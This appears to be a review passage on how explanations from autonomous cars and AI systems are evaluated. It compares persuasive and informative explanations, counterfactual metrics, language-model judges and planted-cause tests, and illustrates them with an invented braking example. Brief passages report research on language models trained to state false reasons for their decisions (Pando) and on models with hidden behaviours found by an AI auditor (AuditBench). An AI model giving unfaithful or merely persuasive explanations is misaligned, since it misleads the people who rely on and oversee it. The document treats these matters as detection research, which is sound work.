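| Experiment | Preference or rated quality | Understanding | Trust | Correct reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic quiz | Yes | Tested | Yes | No |
| Pancake robot and drone | Yes | Self-rated | Yes | No |
| CEMA | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| HEADD | Yes | No | Self-rated ability to judge when to trust | No |
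| Simulated city | Yes | Partly, through repeated mistakes | Yes | Yes |

Koo and colleagues measured how safely people drove, which matters more than whether they liked the messages. But the drivers in their study could steer and brake, so the results may not apply to passengers without controls.

More trust in a system is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. Suppose an assistant gives 100 pieces of advice, 70 right and 30 wrong, and a person has to accept or reject each one. A persuasive explanation makes the person more likely to accept any piece of advice, right or wrong, whereas an informative one helps them recognise the wrong advice.

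| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 62 |
| Persuasive | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 66 |
| Informative | 56 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 74 |

Because most of the advice is right, the persuasive explanation raises the number of correct decisions from 62 to 66 without making the person better at telling good advice from bad. It also leads the person to accept three more pieces of wrong advice. The study of cyberattack alerts for drones found a similar pattern. Researchers therefore need to report results for right and wrong advice separately. Counting only the wrong advice that people accept would not be enough, since someone who rejected all advice would get a perfect score.

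Asking people how comfortable they feel relying on a car does not measure whether they rely on it when they should. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes an online experiment in which people watched three versions of each simulated drive that differed only in the accuracy of the explanations. Viewers rated how comfortable they would be relying on the car and whether they would prefer to take control. This is a good way to isolate the effect of wrong explanations on people's attitudes. But the car always drove correctly and lawfully, so the ratings cannot show whether a good explanation would help someone take over when the car is about to make a mistake.

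## Why there is no agreed measure of a good explanation

Asking people how comfortable they feel is one of many ways to score an explanation. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that found more than 400 measures and sorted them into 41 families. They add that several studies have tested such measures, and that all found many popular ones unreliable.

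An invented example shows how a bad explanation can score well. Engineers build a simulated car that brakes whenever an amber light at a pedestrian crossing is flashing. The light flashes when someone stands at the kerb, but the car does not react to pedestrians themselves. After one stop, the car displays this explanation: "The car braked because it detected a pedestrian. With nobody there, it would have kept going." The second sentence is true, because the light would have been off, but the first is false. Anyone who believes it will wrongly expect the car to brake for a pedestrian at a crossing where the light is broken.

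### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do:

- In an *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do the real task or part of it. For the car, safety drivers would supervise it, and researchers would count the dangerous moments they caught.
- In a *human-grounded* evaluation, ordinary people do a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the system's output.
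- In a *functionally grounded* evaluation, nobody takes part. Researchers calculate a substitute for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions.

Calculated scores are the easiest to obtain, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate after experiments with people had validated them as a stand-in for explanation quality. They proposed a large table of real tasks and explanation methods, from which researchers could learn which of the easier tests predict success in practice. Filling in the table would be expensive because every entry needs an experiment in a real application.

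### Scores that need no people

Researchers often calculate three scores for counterfactual explanations. *Validity* is whether the suggested change alters the decision, *closeness* is how small the change is, and *sparsity* is how few features it involves. The braking explanation is valid in the simulator, because removing the pedestrian also turns off the light. It is also sparse, because it mentions only one change.

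*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a counterfactual may be valid and close to the original input but, like an adversarial perturbation, reveal nothing about the concepts a model relies on.

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 100 methods and found five deficits in how researchers had evaluated them:

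1. **Users.** Only 25 of the 100 papers tested their method on people, and only seven compared it with another method in such a test.
2. **Plausibility.** Most papers assumed that close counterfactuals would make sense to people. But a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to one with two rooms, and it makes no sense.
3. **Sparsity.** The few papers that recommended a number of changes ranged from one to 30. In the first direct tests, people preferred two or three changes to one.
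4. **Coverage.** Only 22% reported how often their method produces good or bad explanations. For some methods, up to 36% of the counterfactuals were unlike any real data.
5. **Comparison.** Only 40% made any comparison between methods, and some of those compared only versions of their own.

One example from Keane and colleagues uses a recording of brain activity. A calculated counterfactual was about ten times closer to the original than the nearest real recording with a different classification, but it contained an unnatural spike. They doubted that users would find either one plausible.

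Newer work has corrected some of these faults. The 2026 study of the bike-sharing system, for example, compared methods and measured coverage, but did not involve users. Amgoud and Cooper have shown that some desirable properties of counterfactuals cannot all hold at once, so no method can fully satisfy every list of requirements.

### Who writes the correct answers?

We usually can't compare an explanation with the correct one, because nobody knows what the correct one is. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish between the features that determine the right output and those that actually influence the model. Experts are good at identifying the first kind. If we asked driving instructors why the car braked at the crossing, they would probably mention the pedestrian, because she is the reason a car *should* brake there. An explanation that cited her would match their answer even if the car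 had braked for some other reason.

People or models therefore write the reference answers for driving systems. Annotators watched human drivers and inferred the reasons that Alpamayo was trained to write, and a language model drafted the causal diagrams for CausalDriveBench. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers can know an agent's overall goal because they choose the reward that trains it. But Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish the agent's "true" sub-goal, meaning what it is trying to do over the next few actions, so researchers may have to decide that by hand.

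Counterfactual outcomes raise a similar problem. Nobody can observe what other drivers would have done, so a forward model or planner has to predict it. If the same simulator produces an explanation and checks it, any mistake in the simulator will affect both the explanation and the check. For example, a simulator in which warning lights never fail would confirm the braking explanation every time.

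*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, finds that benchmarks often report how well a model plans without making the interventions needed to tell whether its reasoning led to the plan.

### Ratings and predictions

Gyevnar and Towers criticise researchers for relying on ratings of satisfaction and trust, which can depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them. They recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as predicting the system's next action or identifying its goal. But the next action may be easy to guess, and a prediction test is meaningless if the explanation already states the action.

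In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals, including losing a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify the goals from four types of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Goals identified correctly |
|---|---|
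| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expected | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Picture with important regions highlighted | 22.5% |

Only the video was clearly better than guessing across the goals. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose, because its rewards were the only negative ones. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

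Being able to predict an AI's answers does not guarantee good decisions when using it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether their fat content was above a certain level. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer. This was a *proxy task*, an artificial substitute for the real one. In another experiment, 65 people saw the AI's answer and explanation and judged the fat content themselves.

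| Task | Explanation most people preferred | Correct with similar meals when the AI was wrong | Correct with ingredients when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI's answer | Similar meals (62%) | 40% | 41% |
| Judge the meal | Ingredients (63%) | 63% | 48% |

The results of the proxy task did not show that similar meals would help people catch the AI's mistakes. In the real task, people preferred the explanation with which they caught fewer mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can accept the AI's advice without studying it. When they asked 11 other people to do the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred being shown similar meals, as people had in the proxy task, probably because thinking aloud made them pay more attention.

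Judging photographs online is very different from supervising a car, but the recent studies of route advice and cyberattack alerts for drones also found that popular or persuasive explanations can lead people to accept more mistakes.

### Language models as judges

A language model can grade thousands of explanations much more cheaply than people can. Foutter and colleagues compared Gemini's judgements of driving models' reasoning with those of four people. One of their measures was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Gemini's kappa with the human majority ranged from 0.52 to 0.83, depending on which parts it compared. The average kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, so the human standard was itself uncertain.

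The simple percentages look better than the kappas. When judging whether the description of the scene supported the justification, Gemini matched the majority in 79 of 91 cases (87%), but its kappa was only 0.52. Chance alone would therefore have produced about 72% agreement, presumably because one verdict was much more common than the other.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which language models reached the same conclusions about explanations as people did, and a warning from another study that the models' answers do not always vary as people's do. It also describes a benchmark in which a language model used explanations to predict another model's behaviour. No explanation method led to better predictions than giving the model no explanation.

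Agreement with human judges would not solve the main problem, because they too can see only whether an explanation fits the scene and the action. The braking explanation fits both. Gyevnár and colleagues therefore call the scores that a language model gave AXIS "perceived correctness".

### Testing an explanation by intervention

*D'BEAST* explains a driving agent's choice by bad experiences during its training, and tests each explanation with three interventions. The first removes those experiences and checks whether the agent then chooses the foil, rather than some third action. The second removes the same number of unrelated bad experiences, which should leave the decision unchanged. The third lets the altered agent keep driving from that moment to see whether the new decision affects the trip.

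The braking explanation could still pass similar tests. If engineers remove the pedestrian from the simulator, the light stops flashing and the car keeps going. If they remove a parked vehicle instead, the car still brakes. The explanation passes both tests and fails only when they remove the pedestrian and keep the light flashing. As with the road marking near schools, someone has to suspect the light before running that test.

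### Planting a cause

Researchers can avoid this problem by building a system whose behaviour has a cause they already know, as with the light at the crossing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used pictures of artificial birds made of six parts, such as wings and a beak. They removed one part at a time and measured how much a network's score changed. The training pictures included birds with missing parts, so the altered birds resembled what the network was trained on. They also converted the birds into silhouettes and into sequences of numbers describing the outline, and ran a separate test with tables of three numbers. They then compared the results of nine explanation methods with the measured effects.

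On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the best method scored 0.38 on silhouettes, 0.52 on outlines and 0.98 on tables. The method that scored 0.98 calculates how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. The reference answer for tables was the effect of lowering an input by one step out of 100, which is almost the same calculation, so the high score partly reflects a shared definition of importance. The same method scored 0.38 on silhouettes, where the reference was the effect of removing a whole part.

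Other researchers test explanation methods by adding a misleading feature to the data. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) adds a feature to the test data that the model never learned to use, such as the word "peach" in sentences of one type. A method that reports this word as important is probably wrong. *Hide and Seek* (2026) puts coloured blocks in some of a network's training pictures, so that the network can learn the colours instead of real concepts. The real concepts should appear less important as more pictures have blocks. None of the three versions of an existing concept-based method showed this reliably on both sets of pictures. The paper's own method did, but the correlations come from only four proportions of pictures with blocks.

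Experiments with planted shortcuts have also shown that faithfulness and plausibility can improve separately. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested methods of training networks to ignore such shortcuts. The methods that most improved the networks' behaviour did not necessarily produce the most plausible explanations.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for systems that explain themselves in words. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each using one to four of ten facts. Some models also learned to state their true rule, some to state a false one confidently, and some to give no reason. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the stated reasons were true, they were at least as useful as any method that examined the model's internals. When the reasons were false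 or missing, methods that traced how each fact affected the output improved prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while several other methods gave no reliable benefit.

Rachum and colleagues propose to measure whether an explanation helps someone repair a system. They would plant faults such as a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, give an AI coding agent one explanation method, and score the system after the repair. For comparison, one agent would get no explanation method, and another would get a description of the fault. The test is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's first level, with developers as the users. As of August 2026, the test had been designed but had no results.

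### Do planted causes resemble real ones?

Zhong and colleagues accept that their models are unrealistic, but argue that a method that struggles with simple rules is unlikely to succeed on harder ones. This is reasonable, and it means that failures are more informative than successes, because a method that finds a coloured block might still miss a cause that involves the car's speed, a shadow and the vehicle behind.

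Success in finding a hidden behaviour also depends on how researchers planted it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) hid 14 kinds of behaviour in language models and sent an AI investigator to find them. With its best tool, the investigator succeeded in 87% of attempts on one group of models, trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less with models trained on demonstrations. Driving policies often learn from demonstrations too, but their faults may not be equally hard to find.

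Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recommend using artificial tests alongside evaluations of real applications. For a car, engineers could plant several different shortcuts in copies of the driving network and publish how many the explanation method finds. This would measure how reliably the method finds those shortcuts, but it would not establish why the original network braked on a particular day.

### What a transparency standard requires

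IEEE 7001, a standard for transparent autonomous systems approved in 2021, sets levels of transparency for different groups of people. For users, the lower levels require a manual and then interactive training material. Level 3 requires a way to ask why the system just did something, and level 4 requires a way to ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanations that adapt to the user's needs.

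Under the standard, the information should be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour. But its levels mainly specify the kind of explanation a system must offer and include no experiment to check whether an answer is faithful. A company that sincerely believed the braking explanation could offer it at level 3 even if it were unfaithful.

Level 4 answers are easier to check because they are predictions. If a user asks what the car would do with a pedestrian waiting and the light broken, and the system answers that it would brake, an inspector can stage the situation and see whether it brakes.

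### One explanation, twelve results

The table gives invented scores for the braking explanation on each kind of measure. The test consists of 100 approaches to crossings. In 48, a pedestrian is waiting and the light is flashing, and in another 48, there is no pedestrian and no flashing light. In two, a pedestrian is waiting but the light is broken, and in the last two, the light is flashing but nobody is waiting.

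| Measure | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Without the pedestrian, the simulated car keeps going | Good |
| Sparsity | One change | Good |
| Closeness | Removing her changes 2% of the image; turning off the light would change 0.1% | Fair |
| Agreement with experts | All three driving instructors mention the pedestrian | Good |
| Satisfaction | 4.6 out of 5 | Good |
| Trust | Rises from 3.0 to 3.5 out of 5 | Good |
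| Language-model judge | Scene, reason and braking are consistent | Good |
| IEEE 7001, level 3 | The car answers when the user asks why | Met |
| Predicting the next action | Right in 96 of 100 approaches | Good |
| Intervention with the light kept on | The car still brakes without the pedestrian | Bad |
| Planted cause | The explanation does not mention the light | Bad |
| Taking over when necessary | A driver who believes it brakes too late at both broken lights | Bad |

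The 96 correct predictions are weaker evidence for the explanations than they seem, because most people would expect a car to brake for a pedestrian without reading any explanation. Testing a group without explanations would show this.

Suppose the car displayed the true explanation instead: "The car braked because the light was flashing. It does not react to pedestrians." The experts would disagree with it, and passengers would probably trust the car less, but a safety driver would know to watch for broken lights. This explanation could easily score lower than the false one on an average of all twelve results.

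Giving more weight to the last three rows would correct the ranking here, but those rows are the hardest to fill in for a real car. Nobody would have planted a cause, so the row that depends on one would be empty. Engineers would keep the light on during the intervention only if they already suspected the light, and broken lights might be too rare to appear in a test of 100 approaches.
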